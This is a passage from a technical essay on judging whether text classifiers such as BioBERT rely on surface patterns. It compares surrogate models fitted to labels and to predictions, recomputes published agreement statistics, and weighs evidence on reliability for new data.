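Here s and o are the contributions of one feature value in the mimic and outcome models. The formula includes their covariance because both models are fitted to the same cases. An unusual sample can therefore shift both curves in the same direction, and that shared noise cancels when one curve is subtracted from the other.

### Checks with known answers

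Tan and colleagues tested the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula adds three points if a suspicious object was the main reason for the stop, one if the sight or sound of criminal activity was a further reason, and one for a bulge in the clothing. They applied it to 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features. The mimic model recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1 and assigned zero to the other features. This was an easy test because an additive model can represent the formula exactly.

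The Chicago data contained 16 features, and the police said that the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model, however, gave weight to the unused features, so they contained information about who would be involved in a shooting. A label surrogate alone would therefore have been misleading about the score, because it can pick up patterns in the data that the audited model doesn't use.

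*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test in which a language model built surrogates of medical risk models, some with deliberately planted flaws, by querying them. Its surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. For two neural networks without planted flaws, access to the networks' weights raised the mean R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. Closely imitating a model's outputs may not require access to its weights, at least when the input is a short list of clinical measurements.

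### Differences, and features that are missing

The most disputed score in the study by Tan and colleagues was COMPAS, a proprietary estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The two surrogates treated the number of previous offences in much the same way, which increased the researchers' confidence that the mimic model was faithful and that differences on other features were meaningful. Judged against the outcomes, the mimic model assigned too much risk to African Americans and women, and too little to white people and people aged 18 and 19.

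These differences have several possible causes. For example, only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and COMPAS may use a simpler formula than the outcome model or may use information that the auditors did not have. Tan and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right without more tests. The outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, so a score that matched them would not necessarily be fair.

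Correlating the two surrogates' errors tests for missing information. If COMPAS uses a feature that predicts reoffending but is absent from the data, both surrogates should make large errors for the same people. The 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and at or near zero for the other three scores. No surrogate of COMPAS, not even a random forest, got its typical error much below 2 points on a ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the fitting data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

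The same correlation would have a different use in a text test. The tester deliberately withholds most of the text from the surrogates, so they always lack relevant information, and the tester wants to know whether the classifier uses it. If the classifier is always right, its predictions match the labels, and the two surrogates make identical errors. If it uses only the surface patterns, a good prediction surrogate makes almost no errors, so there is little to correlate. Strongly overlapping errors are therefore a sign that the classifier uses something in the text that the features leave out and that helps it predict the label correctly.

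### Three datasets and three classifiers

Elangovan and colleagues applied the two-surrogate design to text. They fine-tuned BioBERT on PTM-PPI, the collection of protein pairs from research abstracts, and on ChemProt, which covers relations between proteins and chemicals. They fine-tuned BERT on the inference dataset SNLI. PTM-PPI originally had six kinds of modification, but only phosphorylation had more than 100 training examples, so they reduced the labels to "phosphorylation" and "negative". ChemProt has five relations and a negative label.

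For the two biomedical tasks, they also ran BioBERT on a random selection of unlabelled abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical and biological papers. They kept the quarter of predictions with the highest confidence and drew ten random samples from them.

The table gives the number of positive and negative examples. For ChemProt, "positive" means any of the five relations. For SNLI, the "negative" examples are evidently the neutral ones.

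| Texts and source of labels | Protein pairs | ChemProt | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, true labels | 139 / 1,116 | 4,172 / 2,265 | 366,374 / 182,764 |
| Test set, true labels | 44 / 308 | 3,469 / 2,275 | 6,605 / 3,219 |
| Test set, classifier's predictions | 24 / 328 | 3,726 / 2,018 | 6,462 / 3,362 |
| New abstracts, confident predictions | 250 / 5,000 | 7,500 / 2,500 | – |

On each set of texts, Elangovan and colleagues fitted Naive Bayes, which uses only words, and the stacked tree, which adds the handcrafted features. The next table gives κ between each surrogate and the labels or predictions it was fitted to. The SNLI figures come from surrogates that used the words of the hypothesis.

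| What the surrogate predicts | Surrogate | Protein pairs | ChemProt | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Naive Bayes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| | Stacked tree | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Test labels | Naive Bayes | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| | Stacked tree | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Predictions on the test set | Naive Bayes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| | Stacked tree | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Confident predictions on new abstracts | Naive Bayes | 0.77 | 0.44 | – |
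| | Stacked tree | 0.85 | 0.44 | – |

Elangovan and colleagues focus on the protein results, where the stacked tree's κ is 0.55 for the test labels but 0.73 for BioBERT's predictions on the same pairs. They take this difference as further evidence that BioBERT relied on the handcrafted features, and they interpret the κ of 0.85 on new abstracts as a stronger form of the same effect. They suggest that this reliance may explain why experts judged only 6 of 30 high-confidence phosphorylation predictions correct.

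They found no clear surface pattern for ChemProt and concluded that the SNLI surrogates probably needed other features. They also acknowledged that correlation need not mean causation. Showing that spurious correlations caused the high test scores would take further tests, which they described as difficult to design.

### Fitting and scoring on the same texts

Elangovan and colleagues appear to have scored each surrogate on the texts they had used to fit it. Their published trees confirm this for SNLI. Each endpoint of a tree lists how many of the 9,824 test examples reach it and how many of those have each label. If every endpoint predicts its most common label, the tree fitted to BERT's predictions matches 4,910 of those predictions, a κ of 0.25, and the tree fitted to the true labels matches 4,856 of those labels, a κ of 0.24. Elangovan and colleagues report the same two κ values for the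 version that, like these trees, used the words of both sentences.

Elangovan and colleagues do not report the same counts for the protein trees. But the captions in their appendix describe one tree as fitted to the test labels and another as fitted to the test predictions, and the paper mentions no held-out portion.

In-sample scoring hardly matters for SNLI, because a tree with 16 endpoints cannot memorise much about nearly 10,000 examples. Overfitting is a greater risk for the protein pairs, where there are only 24 positive predictions to fit. Each trigger word has its own distance feature, so the tree has many possible questions to choose from and could find a threshold that isolates a few of the 24 by luck.

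The inflation seems to have been modest, at least for the labels. The label surrogate's κ was 0.54 on the 1,255 training pairs and 0.55 on the test pairs, whereas heavy overfitting should have produced a clearly higher κ on the smaller set. The prediction surrogate may have overfitted more, because it had only about half as many positives to fit as the label surrogate had on the test set.

Elangovan and colleagues interpret 0.54 and 0.55 as evidence that similar surface patterns occur in the training and test labels. The patterns probably are similar, since both sets came from the same collection, but the two numbers don't establish this because they belong to separate trees, which may have used different features. Fitting one tree to the training labels and scoring it on the test labels would have tested the claim directly.

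A tester can guard against overfitting by dividing the test abstracts into several groups, fitting both surrogates on all but one group, scoring them on the remaining one, and repeating until each group has been held out once. This is better than fitting the prediction surrogate to the training texts, because BioBERT learned from the labels of those texts and may have memorised many of them, which would make its predictions close to a copy of the labels. A tester can also shuffle BioBERT's predictions among the pairs and refit the tree many times. Any κ that the tree reaches on shuffled predictions, when scored on the pairs it was fitted to, is due to overfitting.

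The difference between the two surrogates could also be due to chance. By Cohen's approximate formula, the 95% interval is about 0.41 to 0.69 for the label surrogate and 0.58 to 0.88 for the prediction surrogate. If the two values were independent, the interval for their difference of 0.18 would be about −0.03 to 0.39. Both values come from the same pairs, so they are not independent and the true interval could be narrower. A bootstrap that recalculates the difference in each resample accounts for the shared texts, as the covariance does in Distill-and-Compare.

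### Noisy labels can produce the same gap

Labeling errors, rather than reliance on surface patterns, can explain even a reliable gap between the two κ values, because no feature can predict random errors. Suppose a classifier is always right, half the texts are positive, and a surface rule gives the right answer for 80% of them. The rule's κ with the predictions is then 0.60. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of the texts, the rule matches only 74% of the recorded labels and its κ with the labels is 0.48, so the errors alone produce a gap of 0.12.

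This is a real possibility for the protein pairs. Elangovan and colleagues (2022) took the dataset's labels from the IntAct database, which records interactions reported anywhere in a paper, including ones the abstract may not describe. They removed pairs whose names or modification did not appear in the abstract. One of the researchers then read 42 of the remaining positive training examples, judged 23 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 19.

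The negative labels are also uncertain, because IntAct may lack an entry for a modification that the abstract describes. Label quality can affect classifiers as well as the audit. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues found in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* that data quality affected how well relation classifiers transferred to other datasets more than similar wording did.

### Why word counts did so well on new abstracts

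Agreement between Naive Bayes and BioBERT's predictions rose from a κ of 0.25 on the protein test set to 0.77 on the confident predictions from new abstracts, although Naive Bayes used only common words in both cases. Much of the increase probably comes from how the researchers built the two collections.

In the original dataset, positive and negative pairs often come from the same abstract, like the three pairs among AKT1, NR3C1 and PTEN. Such pairs have nearly the same words, so a surrogate can hardly distinguish them by word counts. It has to use features specific to the pair, such as the distance between the names. Adding the handcrafted features raised κ by 0.48.

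Many randomly selected PubMed abstracts have nothing to do with phosphorylation, and words alone are enough to separate most of them from papers about kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups. The 2022 paper reports that "phosphorylation" and "kinase" were among the most common words in the abstracts that yielded confident phosphorylation predictions. On the new abstracts, the handcrafted features raised κ by only 0.08.

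The κ of 0.85, the highest in the study, is therefore weak evidence that BioBERT relied more on distance there than it did on the test set. Most of that agreement may come from BioBERT recognising which abstracts are about phosphorylation, which a biologist would do too. A surrogate fitted to the labels could show how much agreement correct predictions would produce, but these abstracts have no labels.

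Selecting confident predictions may have raised κ as well. Elangovan and colleagues set the confidence cut-off for each label from BioBERT's confidence on its training examples, according to the first version of their paper. But when they used the same procedure on ChemProt, the stacked tree's κ fell from 0.51 on the test set to 0.44 on the confident predictions. ChemProt's five relations may lack a single telling word like "phosphorylation", which would fit the explanation based on the choice of abstracts.

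A tester could separate the two effects by fitting one surrogate to a random sample of all the predictions on new abstracts, and another to predictions on only the abstracts that mention phosphorylation. If κ stayed near 0.85 for both surrogates, neither the confidence cut-off nor the mix of subjects could be the main reason for that value.

The standard error for the protein figures appears to be a misprint. Elangovan and colleagues report 0.3 for both 0.77 and 0.85, based on ten runs. But κ cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible standard error for ten values averaging 0.85 is 0.15, which occurs when nine values are 1 and one is −0.5. The intended figure may have been 0.03 or 0.003, since the standard errors for ChemProt are 0.002. Even a correct figure would measure only the variation between samples of predictions, not how much κ changes when BioBERT is retrained.

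### The small gaps on ChemProt and SNLI

The stacked tree's κ on ChemProt was 0.48 for the test labels and 0.51 for the predictions. Details of the analysis could easily produce a gap of 0.03. In the first version of the paper, the same comparison gave 0.42 and 0.50, a gap of 0.08.

For SNLI the gap was 0.01. Both printed trees split first on whether the hypothesis length is at most 40.5. Elangovan and colleagues describe this feature as a number of words, but a third of the hypotheses are above the threshold, so it must count characters. Among the longer hypotheses, 46% are labeled neutral and BERT predicts neutral for 49%, compared with 26% and 27% among the shorter ones. BERT's predictions therefore correlate with length about as strongly as the labels do.

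Neither printed tree uses negation, although it was among the available features. Both repeatedly use a feature marked LOV, probably the number of words shared by the two sentences. When Naive Bayes was given only the words of the premise, its κ with BERT's predictions was 0.05, and the stacked tree raised it to 0.20. Almost all of that 0.20 must come from the handcrafted features. Using the words of the hypothesis instead raised the tree's κ to 0.34.

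Either classifier may still rely on surface patterns despite these small gaps. If a classifier is 90% accurate, its predictions differ from the labels on only a tenth of the texts, so the best surrogate of a given type can match the predictions at most ten percentage points more often than the labels. With three equally common labels, that limits the gap in κ to about 0.15. A classifier may use length and overlap to get many answers right, but only its wrong answers can create a gap.

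The comparison is thus least sensitive when the classifier does very well on its test set, which is when a tester most needs to know how it does so. High values for both surrogates are still informative because, as Elangovan and colleagues say, a high κ for the label surrogate shows that the dataset allows accurate predictions from surface patterns. Such a test set cannot show whether a classifier uses anything beyond those patterns.

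### BioBERT's 38 errors

A larger gap is possible on the protein test, because BioBERT did much worse there. Elangovan and colleagues do not report BioBERT's κ with the labels, but it can be calculated from their figures. BioBERT predicted phosphorylation for 24 pairs with a precision of 62.5%, so 15 were right and 9 were wrong. Since 44 pairs had that label, it missed 29. Finding 15 of the 44 matches the recall of 34.09% reported in the 2022 paper.

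| | BioBERT: phosphorylation | BioBERT: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: phosphorylation | 15 | 29 | 44 |
| Label: negative | 9 | 299 | 308 |
| Total | 24 | 328 | 352 |

BioBERT's predictions match the labels on 314 of 352 pairs, or 89.2%. The agreement expected by chance is (24 × 44 + 328 × 308) / 352², or 82.4%, so the derived κ is about 0.39.

A surrogate that always gave the true label would have a κ of only 0.39 with BioBERT's predictions, far below the actual surrogate's 0.73. More generally, if the surrogate's answers were related to BioBERT's only through the true label, κ could not exceed about 0.41. Correct answers therefore cannot explain most of the agreement, unless overfitting greatly inflated it. This is better evidence for Elangovan and colleagues' conclusion than the gap between 0.55 and 0.73, because it does not depend on how well a second surrogate fit the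 labels.

Wrong labels weaken the argument only a little. The researchers manually checked BioBERT's most confident test predictions and found that three of the nine apparent false positives were correct predictions with wrong labels. For instance, one abstract reports that the protein Plk1 phosphorylates Hsp70, but the pair is labelled negative. Correcting these three labels raises BioBERT's κ to about 0.46. The check covered only some of the predictions, so other labels may also be wrong.

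The next step is to test the prediction surrogate on the 38 pairs where BioBERT and the labels disagree. Suppose the surrogate also labels 24 pairs positive and shares 18 of them with BioBERT, which gives a κ of 0.73. κ would be the same whether those 18 were all 15 correct positives and three of the nine false ones, or nine correct positives and all nine false ones. If the surrogate reproduced all nine false positives, the surface patterns would be enough to predict those errors. If it reproduced only three, much of the agreement might arise because proteins in a reported relation usually stand close to the word that describes it.

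The 29 misses need a different comparison, because a surrogate that labels most pairs negative will match BioBERT on most of them even if it captures nothing specific to BioBERT. The tester should take the 44 pairs with a phosphorylation label and check whether the surrogate can separate the 15 that BioBERT found from the 29 it missed. The surrogate should succeed if BioBERT found the pairs whose names are close together and missed the ones whose names are far apart.

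By the standard of Geirhos and colleagues, this test could also count against the hypothesis if the errors overlapped no more than expected by chance. Klein and colleagues estimate this chance overlap by simulating pairs of classifiers that make errors independently. They draw each classifier's accuracy from the range of values that fit the observed results, to allow for the uncertainty of a small test set.

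Nine false positives are too few for a precise answer, however, and only six remain once the three wrong labels are corrected. Even if the surrogate reproduced eight of the nine, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to almost 100%. The new abstracts could supply many more false positives, since most of the 30 confident phosphorylation predictions that experts checked were wrong. Someone would have to read a few hundred more predictions, including negative ones, and record which were right. Those labels could also be used to fit the missing label surrogate.

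## Whether agreement predicts reliability on new text

When a surrogate that sees only surface patterns agrees closely with a classifier, Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the classifier has relied on those patterns and that its predictions "may not be reliable". They are more certain about BioBERT, writing that its reliance on surface patterns "will undoubtedly hinder" its performance on other datasets.

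Comparing two classifiers with the same score on the original test set can test whether agreement with the surrogate predicts reliability on new text. If it does, the classifier that the surrogate imitates more closely should usually make more mistakes on text from other sources.

### What the argument assumes

If a simple tree closely reproduces BioBERT's predictions, Occam's razor gives us a reason to doubt that BioBERT learned anything more than the tree expresses. This agreement implies mistakes on new text only if BioBERT keeps following the tree's rule there and the rule is often wrong.

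A simple inequality shows how much depends on the rule being wrong:

|A_f − A_g| ≤ 1 − p_o

On new texts, the accuracies of the classifier and the surrogate can differ by at most the share of texts on which they disagree, because they disagree on every text that only one of them gets right. High agreement therefore means that the two accuracies are close, but both could be low. If the models agree on 95% of the new texts and the surrogate is right on 60%, the classifier's accuracy is between 55% and 65%. With the same agreement and a surrogate that is right on 90%, the classifier's accuracy is between 85% and 95%.

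The argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the surface pattern stops predicting the label outside the original dataset. This holds for the email signature at the third firm, where accuracy falls from about 90% to 30%. But a classifier that used only the signature would probably work as well as before on next month's emails from the original two firms.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) shows how much a pattern can reduce accuracy when its link with the label reverses. It describes film-review classifiers whose training data contained actors' names associated with one sentiment. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifiers misclassified every test review whose name was associated with the opposite sentiment. When the link was less consistent, with names matching their usual sentiment 80% of the time, accuracy on these misleading reviews fell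 by only 4%.

### Six correct predictions out of thirty

The direct evidence for the claim comes from the protein task. In 2022, Elangovan and colleagues ran ten copies of BioBERT, trained on the same data with some randomness, on 18 million PubMed abstracts. They scored every pair of proteins named in each abstract and averaged the ten copies' probabilities, which produced about 1.3 million phosphorylation predictions. They kept the 5,654 predictions that had a high average probability and similar probabilities across the ten copies. People then read the abstracts for 30 of these, drawn at random, and found that only six predictions were right.

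The table compares this result with other checks of BioBERT's phosphorylation predictions. The intervals are exact binomial ones.

| Predictions | Right | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, all | 15 of 24 | 62.5% | 41% to 81% |
| Test set, passing the confidence filter | 9 of 9 | 100% | 66% to 100% |
| New abstracts, passing the filter | 6 of 30 | 20% | 8% to 39% |
| New abstracts, passing the filter and found in at least two abstracts | 16 of 30 | 53% | 34% to 72% |

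The 20% figure comes from 30 predictions that had passed a filter, so it is fairer to compare it with the nine test predictions that also passed than with the usual 62.5%. A reader of the abstracts judged all nine correct, including three that the dataset labels as negative. The drop from 100% to 20% is far too large to be a sampling accident. The 100% is probably too high, though, because Elangovan and colleagues added the condition about similar probabilities after noticing that it separated right from wrong predictions on the test and validation sets.

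The 2023 paper says experts did the check, while the 2022 paper describes it only as human evaluation. For a similar check of the training labels, the 2022 paper says the reviewer was one of its own researchers, who had "basic knowledge" of the subject. Some of the 30 verdicts may therefore be wrong, although many would have to be wrong to close the gap.

BioBERT's mistakes loosely fit the idea that it relied on surface patterns. In 19 of the 24 wrong predictions, the abstract did not describe the predicted relation. For example, one abstract reports that a mutation in the FLT3 gene causes phosphorylation of the gene's products and that cells with the mutation no longer depend on the protein IL3. BioBERT predicted a phosphorylation relation between IL3 and FLT3. The sentence contains both names and a word for phosphorylation, but it links them differently. Three other mistakes came from the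 software that identifies protein names rather than from BioBERT. In the last two, the abstract did not contain a word for phosphorylation, so a rule based on distance to that word could not have produced them.

Elangovan and colleagues also found that the abstracts behind the confident predictions used similar words to those in the training set. BioBERT was fairly good at finding abstracts about the right modification, but made errors in identifying which proteins the modification involved. These findings make unfamiliar vocabulary a less likely explanation for the errors.

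Nobody reported what the surrogate predicted for these 30 pairs, so the link between agreement and error is inferred from two separate facts about BioBERT, its high κ and its low precision. The link would be much better supported if the surrogate, using only surface patterns, had made most of the same 24 mistakes.

### Rare relations also lower precision

Precision can fall on new text even if the classifier works exactly as well as before. It depends on how common true cases are:

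precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

π is the share of pairs that have the relation. The hit rate h is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, which was 15 of 44, or 34.1%, on the test set. The false-alarm rate f is the share of the other pairs that it wrongly labels positive, which was 9 of 308, or 2.9%. On the test set, π was 44 of 352, or 12.5%.

The next table keeps both rates fixed and makes true cases rarer.

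| In 10,000 pairs | Test-set mix | Rarer relation |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,250 | 210 |
| True cases found | 426 | 72 |
| Other pairs | 8,750 | 9,790 |
| False alarms | 256 | 286 |
| Precision | 62.5% | 20% |

If about 2% of pairs have the relation, this calculation gives the observed 20% without any change in BioBERT's ability to tell the two kinds of pairs apart. Nobody has measured the share, but 2% or less is plausible because the original dataset came from papers with a modification recorded in IntAct, whereas most of the 18 million abstracts have nothing to do with phosphorylation.

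The confidence filter complicates the calculation because the rates in the table describe all of BioBERT's predictions, not just those that passed the filter. With the three wrong labels corrected, the filtered predictions included 9 of the 47 true cases in the test set and no false alarms among the other 305 pairs. Seeing none in 305 is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, precision would fall to 20% if about 1.5% of pairs had the relation. If the false-alarm rate was lower, the relation would have to be rarer for precision to fall that far.

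BioBERT probably raises fewer false alarms in off-topic abstracts, such as one about hospital staffing, than in abstracts about kinases, so its false-alarm rate could be lower across all of PubMed than on the test set. This would partly offset the drop in precision caused by true cases being rarer. Precision is therefore hard to predict from the change in the mix of pairs alone.

The last row of the first table partly supports the rarity explanation. Requiring a prediction to appear in at least two abstracts raised precision from 20% to 53% without any change to BioBERT. Real relations are more likely to appear in several papers, so this requirement made true cases more common among the remaining predictions. Precision therefore depends strongly on how candidates are selected, though surface patterns could still have contributed to the original errors.

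Four out of five of BioBERT's predictions are wrong, which is a problem for anyone who plans to add them to a database, whichever explanation is right. But if rarity is the cause, the low precision doesn't show whether BioBERT relies on surface patterns. A classifier that relied on the meaning of every sentence and made random errors at the same rates would have the same precision.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to estimate the hit and false-alarm rates on new abstracts, which means reading pairs that BioBERT labelled negative as well as positive. If 2% of pairs are true cases, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20, so random sampling would be slow. It would take less reading to sample more heavily from pairs that share a sentence with "phosphorylation" and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

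Elangovan and colleagues also report no expert check of BioBERT's ChemProt predictions on new abstracts, although κ was much lower for that task. Such a check would have helped show whether a high κ is a useful warning, because it would have shown whether predictions were more often right when agreement was lower. With only one task checked, the evidence is a single classifier that had both high agreement and low precision.

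The 2022 results for other modifications are another reason to be cautious about precision measured on small samples. For methylation, Elangovan and colleagues report a test precision of 25%, based on four predictions, but 11 of 19 confident predictions on new abstracts were right. Precision therefore does not always fall outside the test set. These results provide no evidence about κ, because no surrogate imitated the methylation predictions.

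### High fidelity with good and bad predictions

Studies of tabular data show more directly that a surrogate's fidelity can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its target. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted to the data and 0.67 for the surrogate.

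The network predicted costs better than the best linear model in the comparison, even though the linear surrogate matched its predictions with a fidelity of 0.92. The 8% of variation that the surrogate missed evidently included much of what made the network accurate. A tester who concluded from the high fidelity that the network had learned little beyond a linear rule, as the argument from Occam's razor suggests, would have underestimated the network.

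Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices bears more directly on new data. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of homes by income, then measured fidelity and error on other homes from that group and on the lowest- and highest-income groups, which were left out of training. Fidelity is again R² between the surrogate and the network, and error is the typical size of a mistake, with larger mistakes counting more.

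| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest-income 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest-income 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Knowing the fidelity in each income group would not have helped predict where the network would do badly. Fidelity was almost the same for the middle and highest-income groups, but the network's error was nearly 80% larger in the highest-income group. The network did better than the surrogate on the middle group but worse on the highest-income homes. In the lowest-income group, fidelity fell by more than half while the network's error hardly changed.

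The error may be larger at the top partly because prices there vary more, which would make them harder for any model to predict. That doesn't explain why the simpler model overtook the network. A more likely reason is that the network's curved rule, fitted to middle incomes, was less accurate than a straight line when extended beyond them.

These surrogates saw the same inputs as the network, whereas a surface-only surrogate is deliberately limited to surface features of the text. Eshbaugh's results are therefore evidence against using fidelity in general to judge whether predictions are good or bad. They do not show whether the fidelity of a surrogate built on carefully chosen spurious features would be a better guide.

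### Rules that fit familiar data and fail on new data

The other assumption is that a classifier will follow the same rule on new text as it did on the test set. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings with 20 types of brackets, nested at most ten levels deep.

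The researchers simplified the vectors that determine the attention weights in the transformer's second layer, keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. Four directions were enough for the simplified model to make almost the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the two models' predictions often differed. The original was nearly always correct on these, so the simplified model understated how well the transformer generalized.

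A second kind of simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, matched the original on every set except strings nested more deeply than any in the training data. On those strings it erred in the opposite direction from the first kind, scoring slightly higher than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

Friedman and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the original models more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was largest when the model had to do something precise, such as repeat a name from earlier in the function. In one case, simplifying a single attention component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on another language. On Java code with deeper nesting, there was no clear difference.

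These simplified models keep most of the original network and take the whole input, unlike a decision tree fitted to a classifier's predictions. A tree that uses only surface patterns has less in common with the classifier, so there is at least as much reason to check that the two still agree on new text.

Elangovan and colleagues found high agreement on new abstracts, but they used a new tree fitted to BioBERT's predictions on those abstracts. This shows that some tree with the same features can imitate BioBERT there, but not that the tree fitted on the test set can. Applying that earlier tree to the new abstracts would test this without any labels.

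### When agreement is a good sign

Other researchers use agreement between models as evidence that predictions are right. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It measures how well a classifier's prediction for one example agrees with that of a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an example according to the most similar training examples. High trust scores identified correct predictions, and low ones identified mistakes, more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did.

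Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement between neural networks to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. They compared hundreds of networks, nearly all of them image classifiers, on more than 20 collections that differed from the training data. On many collections, a network's accuracy on new data was closely predictable from its accuracy on familiar data:

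Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the points lie closer to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line as accuracy did. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can estimate the line's coefficients, a and b, from agreement and use them to estimate accuracy on the new data from the known accuracy.

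For pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear pictures has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192. Applying Φ gives an estimated accuracy of 88% in fog. The line fitted to the networks' true accuracies gives 87%.

The method failed on two of the eight collections in the main comparison (images of cancer tissue and pictures from wildlife cameras), where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. A tester can detect this in advance by checking whether the agreement points form a line. But the agreement line matched the accuracy line only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, it had a different slope or position, so the method does not justify estimating BioBERT's accuracy from its agreement with Naive Bayes or a decision tree.

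Agreement can mean opposite things, depending on how the second model learned and how often it is right. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and is 90% accurate. The table shows how often it is right when it agrees and when it disagrees with each of three second models. The middle row uses the earlier example, in which the surrogate shared 80 of the classifier's 100 mistakes.

| Second model | Classifier right when they agree | Classifier right when they disagree |
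|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 97% | 69% |
| 80% accurate, mostly shared errors | 91% | 86% |
| 30% accurate, independent errors | 79% | 95% |

In the top row, agreement is reassuring because two models that make mistakes independently are unlikely to make the same one. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns from the true labels and has its own weaknesses, so its agreement can be reassuring for this reason. The networks studied by Baek and colleagues also learned from true labels, but the method does not require their errors to be independent.

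In the middle row, agreement provides almost no information about whether a particular prediction is right. A prediction surrogate is likely to produce this pattern because it is fitted to copy the classifier, mistakes included, so its agreement is not independent evidence. Error consistency measures how far a pair of models is from independence, so it can help a tester decide which of these two rows applies.

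In the bottom row, the surface rule has stopped working and is usually wrong, so a prediction that agrees with it is less likely to be correct than one that disagrees. With two labels and independent errors, agreement makes a correct prediction more likely only if the second model is right more than half the time. This is the same hidden premise, applied to individual texts. Agreement with the signature-based rule could therefore be evidence for a prediction about an email from either of the first two firms, but evidence against one about an email from the third.

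These methods also have different purposes. A trust score ranks the predictions of one classifier, the agreement line describes how a group of networks responds to a change of data, and the surrogate test is supposed to show whether one classifier will do worse than others with similar test scores. Evidence that agreement works for one of these purposes does not show that it works for another.

### Tests across many classifiers

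Testing the claim properly requires many classifiers. Recent studies have come close to such a test, although they did not fit surrogates to predictions. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared popular models that were trained on the SQuAD dataset and answer questions by picking out words from a passage. For each of five known surface patterns, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the pattern could solve and those it could not. They measured reliance by how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group.

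They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on five other datasets. The table compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Dataset used for the accuracy ranking | Match with the ranking by low reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
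| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Models that relied less on surface patterns were usually more accurate on three of the new datasets, but there was little or no connection on the other two. Picking the model with the best score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could yield one with 23% more average reliance than the most robust model. The relationship varies too much between datasets for reliance to dependably predict accuracy on an arbitrary new one.

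Models with higher accuracy on SQuAD itself also relied less on the patterns, so ordinary test accuracy could account for much of the link between reliance and accuracy on other datasets. A surrogate test is useful only if it adds information beyond the test score developers already have.

Štefánik and colleagues also found evidence against the assumption that surface patterns stop working on a new dataset. They trained the same type of network on each of the other datasets and tested its reliance on SQuAD's patterns. When the patterns did not help, accuracy fell by about 15% for the network trained on TriviaQA and 16% for the one trained on SearchQA, compared with 3% for the one trained on SQuAD. The same patterns evidently work in several datasets, so a model that relies on them may still score well on another dataset. Shared patterns cannot fully explain the table, however, because training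 on TriviaQA encourages strong reliance on them, yet scores on TriviaQA still rank the models well. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distorts the rankings there.

A more controlled experiment shows why agreement on familiar data can fail to separate good classifiers from bad ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking that the brackets were properly nested. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

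The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested. Many models treated nearly all of these strings as valid, as the counting rule would, while many others rejected most of them. On the familiar strings, a surrogate that only counted brackets would have had a κ of at least 0.98 with all 270 models. This high agreement would have suggested that every model relied on counting, including those that had learned to check nesting.

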